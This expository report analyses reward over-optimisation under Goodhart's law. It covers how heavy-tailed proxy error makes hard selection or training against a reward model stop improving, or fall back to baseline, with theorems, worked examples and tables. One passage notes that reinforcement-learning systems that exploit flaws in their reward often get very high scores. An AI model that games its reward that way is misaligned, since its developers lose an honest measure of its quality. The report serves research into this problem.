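# Reward over-optimisation and heavy-tailed proxy error

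## Proxies, errors and selection: the terms of the problem

Reward over-optimisation is the loss of real quality caused by optimising too hard for an imperfect measure of it. It can arise wherever people cannot measure what they want and select on a substitute, or proxy. A proxy contains error, so a candidate can rank at the top because it is very good or because it has a very large error in its favour. Whether hard selection mostly finds good candidates or large errors depends on how often very large errors occur, and on whether they are more common among good candidates or bad ones. Economists and anthropologists described the general problem decades ago. Much of the recent mathematics comes from research on artificial intelligence, because developers now train and choose language models using automated scores.

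Take an employer who hires by test score. The employer wants people who will do the job well, but nobody can observe that until months after the hire. Write V for a candidate's true value (here, later performance in the job), U for the proxy score and X for the error, which is the gap between them:

U = V + X

X represents everything that affects the score but not performance, such as a bad night's sleep, a coached answer, or a question that happened to come up in last week's practice.

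In AI development, the test is a reward model. Developers train it on human judgements, commonly choices between pairs of answers, and it then scores any new answer. V is how good the answer really is, U is the score, and the error X might include extra points for length or a confident tone. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a reward learned from data always has some error, because the data are limited and the human judges have biases.

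The equation holds for any score, because X is defined as the difference between the score and the true value. Assumptions enter with claims about X. If X is independent of V, the correlation between proxy and true value is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true value. A test with as much error variance as real variance therefore has a correlation of 0.71 with performance across all applicants, but the employer hires only from the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same formula, writing the model as M = G + ξ, and then ask what happens to the correlation among the top scorers alone.

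### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply, and each tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the aggregates chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account on a central-banking blog, evidently by Goodhart, describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

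Most people quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers usually credit it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the rewording to Keith Hoskin a year earlier and credit Strathern with spreading it. Under both versions, the measure stops being informative, but the thing one wanted could have improved, stayed the same or got worse.

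Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise in it. In the extremal variant, selection reaches candidates so unusual that the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The causal variant requires an intervention, as when a teacher changes students' grades, which raises the measure without improving their learning. In the adversarial variant, other people with their own aims exploit the measure, as job applicants do when they buy the test questions in advance.

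The additive model with independent error is the regressional variant. If the error can depend on true value, the model also covers extremal cases. Goodhart's own example fits the causal and adversarial variants better, because a new policy gives the people it affects a reason to change their behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant use Gaussian noise for the regressional variant. With that noise, candidates above a high cut-off still have more true value than the rest, though less than their scores suggest. Newer mathematical work examines whether this also holds for other kinds of noise.

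### Three ways of pushing on a proxy

Three optimisation procedures recur in the literature. The simplest is threshold selection, which keeps every candidate whose score exceeds a cut-off and then chooses among them at random. One can state the optimisation pressure as the cut-off or as the fraction α of candidates that exceed it, so hiring from the top 1% means α = 0.01. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this procedure could model an agent that settles for any acceptable action.

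In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This requires no retraining. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, stress that the procedure uses only the ranks of the scores, so doubling or squaring positive scores doesn't change which answer wins. They also show how quickly the procedure comes to depend on the extreme top of the ranking as n grows. If u is the winner's position in the score distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, then u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. With 64 draws, the winner comes from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%. A fault confined to that top 1% would barely affect the reward model's average accuracy but could affect nearly half of the answers users receive.

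The third procedure, training with a KL penalty, changes the model that produces the candidates. A policy, in this usage, is a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, and the reference policy π₀ is the model as it stood before optimisation. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the first term is the average proxy score and the second charges for straying from the reference policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

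KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with a compliment, the trained policy does so in half of them, and nothing else changes. The divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat, and developers often adjust it during training to hold the divergence near a chosen target. Kwa and colleagues describe the penalty's purpose as keeping the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where its errors are hopefully small.

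Divergence in nats also gives a rough common scale for all three procedures. Keeping the top fraction α moves the distribution of candidates by ln(1/α) nats, which is 4.6 for the top 1%. Best-of-n moves it by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats when scores have no ties, which is 3.2 for n = 64. Procedures with equal divergence can still have different effects, because a penalty on the average divergence leaves open where training changes the distribution, whereas the two selection rules fix in advance how much extra weight each rank receives.

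### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution contains its extreme values. When selecting for high scores, the upper tail of the error matters most, since a large negative error only rules a candidate out. An error is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential function of x, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, an error X is heavy-tailed when, for every t > 0, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases. Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws, the log-normal distribution and Student's t are heavy-tailed.

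Three standard examples show the difference. The Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the exponential has mean 1, and the power law has P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x of 1 or more. Their standard deviations are similar, at 1, 1 and about 0.87 respectively.

| Chance of exceeding | Gaussian | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 1 in 741 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 27 |
| 5 units | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 148 | 1 in 125 |
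| 10 units | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The exponential produces more errors above 3 units than the power law does, and almost as many above 5. Someone with a few hundred measurements would struggle to tell the two apart. They differ more clearly further out. One in eight power-law errors above 5 units is also above 10, compared with one in 148 for the exponential and about one in 4 × 10¹⁶ for the Gaussian. So once an error is large, a heavy tail makes a much larger one fairly likely, and a selector who keeps raising the threshold will keep finding candidates that pass it because of error.

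A language model with a limit on output length can produce only finitely many outputs, so no score on those outputs can be heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. Kwa and colleagues call a reward or an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range. In practice, the question is whether such a distribution fits well over the range that selection reaches.

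### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

The mildest outcome is that the winner's score overstates its true value. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Suppose job performance averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the test adds an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. Each applicant's score is unbiased. Yet if the employer tests 100 people and hires the top scorer, the winning score averages about 85 and the winner's true value about 68. The gap of 17 or 18 points arises because picking the highest score favours lucky errors. With 1,000 applicants, the winning score rises to about 96 and the true value to about 73, so both the overstatement and the benefit of selecting grow. The employer should discount the scores but has no reason to hire differently, because a uniform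 discount doesn't change the ranking.

True value can also plateau. The employer raises the cut-off and scores go up, but the recruits are no better than before. Extra selection then wastes applicants and effort but does not make the recruits worse.

A third possibility is that true value rises with selection pressure up to a point and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, and researchers have seen it when they trained language models hard against reward models. Past that point, the employer would do better with a lower cut-off, though hiring by the test may still beat hiring at random.

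The last outcome is a fall below baseline, the average true value of a candidate drawn at random (50 points in the example). Error that is independent of true value cannot cause this under threshold selection or best-of-n, so a fall below baseline is a sign that large errors go with poor candidates. For independent error and true values with an upper limit, Gui and colleagues find a steady rise under Gaussian error, a plateau under two-sided exponential error, and an eventual return to baseline under heavy-tailed error.

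### Why "strong Goodhart" is an unsafe label

The literature uses conflicting names for these outcomes. In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "strong version of Goodhart's law", which describes a fall below baseline, where one ends up worse off than if one had done nothing.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for a negative correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers. If the correlation is negative above some cut-off, then some stricter cut-off must yield less true value, though not necessarily less than no selection would. In one of their central examples, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. As the cut-off gets stricter, expected true value rises, then drops sharply and ends where it would have been with no selection.

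Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" to mean that true value goes to its minimum. Suppose harder selection lowers the average true value of the employer's recruits from 50 to 30 and keeps it there, on a scale that starts at 0. Sohl-Dickstein's definition covers this case, but Majka and El-Mhamdi's does not, because 30 is above the minimum.

The term "weak" is also used inconsistently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it for cases where the correlation among top scorers shrinks to zero and further optimisation is useless, but they also describe a "very weak" law for Gaussian error, where the correlation shrinks slowly and true value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call that Gaussian case "benign" and define "weak" as any case in which expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum. Read literally, that definition also covers all of their "strong" cases. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025)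 uses "benign" for a different situation, in which optimisation stays useful because true value has a heavier tail than the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify that situation as "no Goodhart" when the error is light-tailed.

Usage differs most for the word "catastrophic". Kwa and colleagues use it for optimisation that leaves true value no higher than the base model's, which is a return to baseline. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an effect as "catastrophic worst-case" when true value falls without limit. The rest of this report uses the terms overstatement, plateau, decline from the peak and fall below baseline. It uses "return to baseline" for a decline that ends level with random choice.

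## What a very high score reveals when error is independent of true value

The simplest assumption about a proxy's error is that it is independent of true value, so the errors of good and bad candidates come from the same distribution. Real scores rarely satisfy this exactly, but the assumption makes the effect of the tails easy to see, because every difference in outcome comes from the shapes of the error and true-value distributions.

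### What one score implies

A candidate with score u and true value v must have an error of exactly u − v. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible v, given the score, is proportional to

f_V(v) · f_X(u − v)

where f_V is the density of true values among all candidates and f_X is the density of errors. The first factor measures how common such candidates are. The second measures how probable it is that one of them would have the error needed to reach u. A better candidate needs a smaller error, so a high score counts in favour of high true value only to the extent that the smaller error is more probable than the larger one.

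Suppose each answer to a maths problem is wrong (V = 0) or right (V = 1) with equal chance, and the error follows the power law P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x of 1 or more. (Every error is then at least 1, but adding a constant to all scores doesn't change their ranking.) An answer that scores 5 is either right with an error of 4 or wrong with an error of 5. The density of this power law is 3/x⁴, so the smaller error is (5/4)⁴ ≈ 2.4 times as probable, and the answer is right with probability 0.71. At a score of 10, the possible errors are 9 and 10. The smaller is only 1.5 times as probable, and the probability that the answer is right drops to 0.60. At a score of 100, it is 0.51. The probability falls because the two possible errors always differ by one point, and that difference has less effect on their relative probability as both errors grow.

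For threshold selection with a cut-off t, the calculation uses the chance of exceeding a value in place of the density:

E[V | U > t] = P(X > t − 1) / (P(X > t − 1) + P(X > t))

At a threshold of 2, every right answer passes, but only one in eight wrong answers does. The average true value of the selected answers is 8/9, up from the baseline of 1/2, and the selector keeps 56% of all answers. Raising the threshold further lowers this average. The table compares this power law with an exponential error that also starts at 1, with P(X > x) = e^(−(x − 1)), and with a standard Gaussian error. Each cell gives the average true value of the selected answers and, in brackets, the share of answers kept.

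| Threshold | Power law | Exponential | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 (56%) | 0.73 (68%) | 0.87 (9%) |
| 5 | 0.66 (1.2%) | 0.73 (3.4%) | 0.99 (0.0016%) |
| 10 | 0.58 (0.12%) | 0.73 (0.02%) | 0.9999 (6 × 10⁻¹⁸%) |

Far fewer answers pass the same threshold under Gaussian error than under the other two, so it is fairer to compare the same share of answers in each case. Among the top 1.2% of answers by score, the average true value is 0.66 under the power law, 0.73 under the exponential and 0.94 under the Gaussian. The three error distributions have similar standard deviations, so the typical size of the errors cannot explain the gap.

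### Three limits when true value is bounded

Gui and colleagues prove that these three patterns cover a wide range of cases. Their central quantity is the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls:

ψ(x) = −d/dx ln f_X(x)

In the example, the log-odds that an answer is right go up by the integral of ψ from u − 1 to u, where ψ(x) is how quickly the log-probability of an error falls as its size x grows. For a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, ψ(x) is x/σ², which keeps rising. For an exponential error with rate λ, it is always λ. For the power law in the example, it is 4/x, which falls towards zero.

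The theorem assumes that true value is bounded and independent of the error, that true values close to the maximum occur with positive probability, and that ψ(x) approaches some limit λ* as x grows. The expected true value at a very high score then approaches

E[V · e^(λ*V)] / E[e^(λ*V)]

which is the average of the original population after giving each candidate a weight of e^(λ*V). If λ* is zero, all weights are equal and the average is the baseline. This is the heavy-tailed case, which also includes stretched exponentials such as e^(−√x). If λ* is infinite, as with Gaussian error, all the weight moves to the highest true value. A finite positive λ*, as with exponential or logistic error, gives a plateau somewhere in between. In the 0-or-1 example λ* is 1, the odds of a right answer are e to 1, and the plateau is e/(1 + e) = 0.73. Harder selection under either a threshold or best-of-n leads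 to the same limits, because the selected scores move ever further out.

The plateau can be high or low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out the case where true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with rate λ. Once the threshold exceeds 1, the average true value of the selected candidates is 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ, however strict the cut-off. If the average error is a tenth of the range of true values (λ = 10), this is 0.90, close to the best possible. If the average error is as large as the whole range (λ = 1), it is only 0.58. The average stays constant because the exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that the amount by which an error overshoots a threshold has the same distribution whatever the threshold is. Once the threshold exceeds 1, raising it further therefore discards candidates without regard to their true value.

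The correlation between proxy and true value does not determine which limit applies. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 512 draws at six correlations between 0.5 and 0.95. With Gaussian error, true value never began to fall. With Student's t errors of six or fewer degrees of freedom, which have power-law tails, it began to fall at every correlation, including 0.95. Better overall accuracy delays and softens the decline but does not change the limit.

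Selection can still work when the correlation between score and true value falls among the selected candidates. When true value and error are both Gaussian, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation among the top fraction α shrinks roughly as 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))), where ε² is the ratio of error variance to true variance. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 in the whole population and below 0.2 among the top one in a million. Yet the true values of those top candidates average 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation among them is low because their scores are so close together that the differences reveal little about quality.

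Power-law error can turn the correlation negative. In the 0-or-1 example, an error that exceeds x does so by x/2 on average, so the average excess grows with x. Wrong answers need an error above 5 to pass a threshold of 5, and those that pass score 7.5 on average, while right answers need an error above only 4 and average 7.0. Among the answers that pass, a higher score is therefore evidence that the answer is wrong.

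El-Mhamdi and Hoang also report a numerical result that does not fit this pattern. For log-normal error and evenly spread true values, their computations show true value rising, falling, and then rising again to a higher level than before. They warn that the computations may be unreliable. Gui and colleagues prove that true value tends to the baseline in the limit when error is log-normal, so even if the second rise is real, true value must eventually fall back towards the baseline.

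### Why a log-concave error density rules out a decline

The limit describes extreme scores, but a developer also wants to know whether true value can fall as the score rises toward those extremes. It cannot if the error density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is a concave function or, equivalently, that ψ never decreases as the error grows. Gaussian, exponential, two-sided exponential and logistic densities are log-concave, and no heavy-tailed density is.

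For any two true values, a and a higher value b, a score of u changes the log-odds in favour of b by the integral of ψ from u − b to u − a. Raising u slides this interval to the right without changing its length. If ψ never decreases, the integral cannot shrink, so a higher score never makes b less probable relative to a. This holds for every pair of true values, so expected true value never falls as the score rises. A stricter threshold then removes the candidates with the lowest expected true value, and a larger n in best-of-n never lowers the winner's score or, therefore, its expected true value. For Gaussian error, Gui and colleagues find that expected true value rises with the score at a rate of Var(V | U = u)/σ², the remaining variance of V divided by the error variance. This rate is positive as long as the true value is still uncertain given the score.

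The condition is exact in the sense that, as Gui and colleagues show, for any error density that is not log-concave there is some pair of true values for which expected true value falls as the score rises over some range.

Log-concavity is therefore a stricter condition than light tails. Suppose that 99% of errors in the maths example come from a standard Gaussian and the other 1% from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. The mixture is light-tailed, and extreme selection would eventually find only right answers. But the probability that an answer is right is about 0.93 at a score of 3.5 and only 0.51 at a score of 6, because almost every error that large comes from the wide component. It gets back to 0.95 only at a score of about 300. About one answer in 340 scores above 6, so a selector would easily reach scores that high, but none would ever reach 300. So light-tailed errors don't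 guarantee that higher scores are more reliable in the range a selector can reach.

### True value without an upper limit

When true value has no maximum, a very high score could come from an exceptional candidate as easily as from an exceptional error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, illustrates this by plotting true value on one axis and error on the other, and considering only the points where the two add up to more than t. If both are Gaussian, the most probable of these points lie in the middle, with a fair amount of each. Going from 4 to 5 standard deviations in either one lowers the probability by a factor of about 100, so two moderate values are much less rare than one extreme value. If both are heavy-tailed, extreme values are comparatively less rare, and the probable points lie near the two ends of the line where the sum equals t, with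 either the value or the error accounting for nearly all of it. Exponential tails are the boundary between the two patterns.

Kwa and colleagues state this as two theorems about E[V | X + V ≥ t], the average true value V when the score X + V is at least t, as t goes to infinity. Both theorems require the error X to be independent of V.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It has three conditions:

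- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, then P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches 0.

The average true value above the threshold then returns to the baseline, E[V]. The second condition is slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness, but power laws, log-normals and stretched exponentials all satisfy it. The ratio is 2 because a large sum of two such errors nearly always contains one huge error and one ordinary one, and either of the two can be the huge one.

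The proof divides the possible values of V into four regions, using a boundary h(t) that goes to infinity much more slowly than t. The power law 1/x³ again serves as an example, with t = 10,000 and h = 100.

- **V below −h.** Finite mean implies that these very poor candidates contribute little to the average before selection. They need an even larger error than the rest to pass, so selection makes them rarer still.
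- **V between −h and h.** Nearly all candidates are here. The chance of an error large enough to pass differs by only about 3% between V = 0 and V = 100. The threshold therefore lets through an almost unbiased sample of this region, with an average close to the baseline.
- **V between h and t − h.** Both the value and the error would have to be large at once, and subexponential tails make this far less likely than a single huge error.
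- **V above t − h.** The value alone nearly reaches the threshold. These candidates are extremely good, but V has too light a tail for them to make up a noticeable part of the average.

The exponent p must exceed 1 because of the last region. A candidate there has a true value of about t, so the region adds roughly t · P(V > t)/P(X > t) to the average. This term vanishes only if large values are rarer than large errors by a factor that grows faster than t.

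Theorem 6 covers very light error tails. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches 0, and V has a finite mean and no upper bound, the average true value above the threshold grows without limit, whatever the tail of V looks like.

Its proof is short. Choose any level c and compare candidates below c with candidates above c + 1. A candidate in the lower group needs an error at least one point larger. The odds of finding a selected candidate in the lower group are therefore at most

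[P(X > t − c)/P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c)/P(V > c + 1)]

The second factor is fixed and the first goes to zero, so nearly all selected candidates eventually lie above c. Since c was arbitrary, the average has no upper bound. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to the 2023 post, notes that any fixed step would work in place of one point, and that if the tail of the error falls in large jumps, the average may not settle to a limit.

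Exponential error meets the conditions of neither theorem. It is not subexponential, and with rate λ, P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) stays at e^(−λ). The outcome depends on the distribution of V. If V is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the error is exponential with rate 1, selection weights each candidate by e^v. This shifts the distribution of V among selected candidates up by exactly one standard deviation, and stricter thresholds bring no further gain. Error that is light-tailed in the broad sense can therefore still limit the average true value of selected candidates, even if true value is unbounded.

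Kwa and colleagues checked the theorems by simulating best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. With normal error, true value rose steadily as the number of draws increased. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, true value never rose noticeably above the baseline, even though true value had twice the spread of the other errors they tested.

### When both tails are power laws

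El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the case where true value V and error X both have power-law tails, with P(V > v) falling as v^(−a) and P(X > x) as x^(−b). The smaller exponent means the heavier tail, and both exponents are above 2, so both variances are finite. If true value has the heavier tail (a < b), the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers approaches 1. The proxy becomes a better measure as selection gets stricter, because a very high score almost always belongs to a candidate with very high true value. If the error has a much heavier tail, the correlation turns negative and then tends to zero.

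El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the correlation as negative whenever the error has the heavier tail, but their formula gives a positive correlation when the exponents differ by less than 1. With a = 4 and b = 3.5, for example, the constant they describe as positive is negative, which makes the correlation positive. The sign changes at a difference of 1, which matches the extra factor of t in Theorem 5.

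Suppose, for example, that a = 3.5 and b = 3, which falls in this band. At a threshold of 10,000, about 99 in 100 selected candidates have ordinary true values and huge errors. The remaining one has a true value above the threshold, around 14,000 on average, which adds about 140 to an average true value that would otherwise be 1.4 among those selected. At a threshold of one million, only one selected candidate in 1,000 has a true value above the threshold, but it adds about 1,400 to the average.

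| Exponents | Typical selected candidate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| a < b | Outstanding, with an ordinary error | Grows without limit |
| a between b and b + 1 | Ordinary, with a huge error | Grows without limit, owing to rare outstanding candidates |
| a > b + 1 | Ordinary, with a huge error | Returns to baseline |

In the middle row, an investor who backs thousands of selected projects would do very well, but an employer who makes one hire would almost certainly be disappointed. Theorems about expected value do not capture this difference.

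### The same mathematics in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians reached closely related results decades before anyone applied them to Goodhart's law. They asked what to conclude when an observation is very far from prior expectations. An observation is an unknown quantity plus measurement error, just as a score is true value plus error, and the prior distribution for the unknown quantity corresponds to the distribution of V.

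Bruno de Finetti first described the problem of conflict between an observation and the prior, and Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 worked out much of the theory. According to *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006), their papers gave sufficient conditions for the analysis to reject either the observation or the prior in favour of the other. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) states that heavy-tailed models usually resolve the conflict in favour of the source with the lightest tails.

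The applicants in the previous section's example have an average performance of 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the employer's test has an error with the same standard deviation. If an applicant scores 150 and both distributions are Gaussian, the best estimate of their performance is 100. That would require one-in-3.5-million talent and a separate one-in-3.5-million stroke of luck, and neither the test result nor the employer's experience supports that explanation. If the error has a power-law tail and performance is Gaussian, the estimate moves back towards 50 as the score gets more extreme, and the natural explanation is a leaked answer sheet. If performance has the heavy tail and the error is Gaussian, the best estimate is close to 150.

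Statisticians usually want an estimate to return to the prior when a reading is extreme, because this prevents one corrupted reading from spoiling the estimate. The same behaviour is a problem under selection, because a selector doesn't come across outliers by accident and ignore them, as a statistician can, but searches thousands of candidates for the most extreme score and then acts on it.

### Is error heavier-tailed than true value?

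When error is independent of true value, true value falls back to baseline at very high scores only if the error has a substantially heavier tail. Nobody has shown that it does in general, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves open whether the true value of, say, a research plan is heavy-tailed or light-tailed. The paper recommends making the evaluator's errors light-tailed, since that is safe in either case.

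One critic objected that error and true value could both be extremely heavy-tailed, perhaps to about the same degree, in which case the theorems would allow almost any outcome. Kwa replied that Goodhart failures are common in practice, and that most measures work only because people notice and fix them when they stop tracking the goal. He also pointed to reinforcement learning, where systems that exploit a flaw in their reward often get very high scores. He conceded that errors might be smaller than true values if the reward model were as capable as the system it judged and developers kept updating it with new data.

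This reply makes large errors plausible but does not establish that error is heavier-tailed than true value. Failures would also be common if error depended on true value, as Kwa expects, and then the tails need not be heavy at all. People also remember and report a measure's failures more readily than its successes. A proper test would compare the two tails directly, but that requires reliable measurements of true value for the highest-scoring candidates, and people use a proxy because they lack those measurements. The comparison is possible where a reliable check exists, as with formal proofs or programs that can be tested.

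### Independent error cannot take selection below baseline

However heavy its tail, independent error can do only limited damage. A candidate with true value v passes a threshold t with probability

w(v) = P(X ≥ t − v)

A larger v lowers the error needed, so w(v) never decreases as v increases. The average true value of the selected candidates is

E[V · w(V)]/E[w(V)] = E[V] + Cov(V, w(V))/E[w(V)]

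and the covariance cannot be negative. To check this, draw two candidates independently, with true values V and V′. The product (V − V′)(w(V) − w(V′)) is never negative, because the two differences never have opposite signs, and the covariance is half its expected value. In the maths example at a threshold of 5, right answers pass with probability 1/64 and wrong ones with probability 1/125. The second term comes to 0.16, which added to the baseline of 0.50 gives the 0.66 in the table.

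*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a proof that needs no algebra. Among candidates with a given error x, the average true value is the baseline, because error is independent of true value. Those who pass have a true value of at least t − x, so selection removes only the group's lowest members, which cannot lower its average. This holds for every x, so the average true value of all selected candidates is at least the baseline.

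The same argument works for best-of-n with a different w. A candidate with true value v wins if its score v + X beats the other n − 1 scores, which happens with probability E[F(v + X)^(n−1)], where F(u) is the share of candidates scoring below u. This probability also never decreases as v increases. More generally, the result holds for any rule under which a higher score never reduces a candidate's chance of selection.

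The guarantee applies to such rules, but an individual high score can still indicate a below-average answer. Suppose right answers should score 1 and wrong answers 0, but a glitch adds exactly 10 points to one answer in 100, regardless of quality. All other scores are accurate. A score of 10 is then higher than 99% of all scores, yet every answer that gets it is wrong. A threshold of 10 also keeps the answers that score 11, all of which are right, and the average quality of the answers it keeps equals the baseline.

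The proof uses independence only to assume that the error distribution is the same for every v. If poor candidates have larger or more variable errors than good ones, they may pass a high threshold more often, even though they need a larger error to reach it. Selection can then do worse than a random draw.

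## How much selection is too much

The limits in the previous section describe what happens as the cut-off goes to infinity. In practice, selection stops at a finite cut-off, so it matters where true value peaks and how fast it falls after that.

### The marginal candidate

Write A(t) = E[V | U > t] for the average true value above a cut-off t, and g(t) = E[V | U = t] for the expected true value of a candidate who scores exactly t. Raising the cut-off slightly removes only the candidates at the cut-off, so

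dA/dt = h(t) · (A(t) − g(t))

where h(t), the density of scores at t divided by the share of candidates above t, is always positive. The average therefore falls exactly when the candidates at the cut-off are better than the average of those above it. A school class works the same way, since its average mark drops when an above-average pupil leaves.

In the maths example with power-law error, the average peaked at a cut-off of 2. An answer that scores just above 2 is right with probability 16/17, or about 94%, while all answers above 2 taken together are right only 89% of the time, so raising the cut-off to discard those just above 2 lowers the average. If g has a single peak, the best cut-off lies below that peak, because candidates at the peak are better on average than those with higher scores.

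Management researchers have studied a similar effect in people's careers. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) argue that because noise and self-reinforcing success weaken the link between ability and performance, an extreme result can be a sign of an unreliable record more than of exceptional ability.

Suppose, for example, that half of all performers are skilled and succeed at a project with probability 0.8, while the other half succeed with probability 0.5. Everyone does ten projects. Half of each group work in fields where the outcomes of projects are independent, and the other half in fields where the outcome of the first project determines the other nine.

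| Successes out of 10 | Share skilled at exactly this score | Share skilled at this score or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

About 92% of the perfect records come from the self-reinforcing fields, where one success was enough. An employer should therefore set the cut-off at 8, because raising it to 9 would discard a group in which 87% are skilled and keep one in which 70% are.

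*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that the average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and later fall. In its model, performance in each period is skill plus noise, and skill is unrelated to risk-taking. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) reaches a harsher conclusion, that a forecaster who correctly predicted a big hit may have poor judgement. This can happen if poor forecasters make wilder predictions, so that error depends on ability.

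### Correlation among the selected

El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead look for a negative correlation between score and true value within the top fraction α. The two tests are related by an identity for the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation:

Cov(U, V | U > t) = ∫ₜ^∞ (A(s) − A(t)) · P(U > s)/P(U > t) ds

The covariance compares the average at the current cut-off with the average at every stricter one, weighting each stricter cut-off by the share of candidates who would still pass. The turning-point condition compares the current cut-off only with a slightly stricter one.

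The correlation can turn negative while stricter selection is still raising the share of right answers. Suppose that answers are right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0) with equal chance and that the error follows Student's t with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls like 1/x³. The correlation turns negative once the selector keeps less than the top 36% of answers, of which 72% are right. The share of right answers keeps rising until the selector keeps only the top 18%, where it peaks at 74%. The correlation turns negative earlier because a few answers with huge errors strongly affect it.

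Whenever the average rises to a single peak and then falls, the correlation turns negative before the peak, so someone who stops when the correlation reaches zero stops too early. The correlation also depends on the scale of the scores, so taking logarithms could change its sign, whereas the location of the peak depends only on how the scores rank the candidates.

### A rule of thumb and its origin

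El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counter-productive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than ε, the noise-to-signal ratio. Rearranging the earlier formula for the overall correlation ρ gives

ε = √(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, the rule requires keeping at least the top 48% (the paper gives 49%). With 0.99, the minimum is the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. By this standard, nearly every employer and university selects too strictly.

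The rule comes from a case in which true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. If the errors are small, then near the turning point the true value of the selected candidates falls short of the maximum by an average of about

(α + σ²/α)/2

where σ is the standard deviation of the error. The first term is the cost of keeping a wide range of candidates, and the second is the cost of selecting on error. The shortfall is smallest when α = σ. True values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, so σ = ε/√12, and the turning point is at about 0.29ε. The paper's formulas for this case treat the variance as 1, which makes several of its constants wrong.

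So the rule is too strict by a factor of about 3.5, even in the case it came from. At a correlation of 0.99, the average keeps rising until selection narrows to about the top 4%, and a correlation of 0.9994 is enough to justify keeping only the top 1%.

The decline after the turning point is also slow. The paper illustrates this case with ε = 1/256 and an error whose tail falls like 1/x^2.5. With corrected constants, the results are:

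| Fraction kept | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 in 900 (turning point) | 0.999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 3 million | 0.88 |
| 1 in 150 million | 0.64 |

Selection stops helping at the turning point, but serious harm begins only at much stricter cut-offs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation among selected candidates can approach −1/2 near the turning point, even when the errors are tiny. Despite this correlation, those candidates are still close to the best possible.

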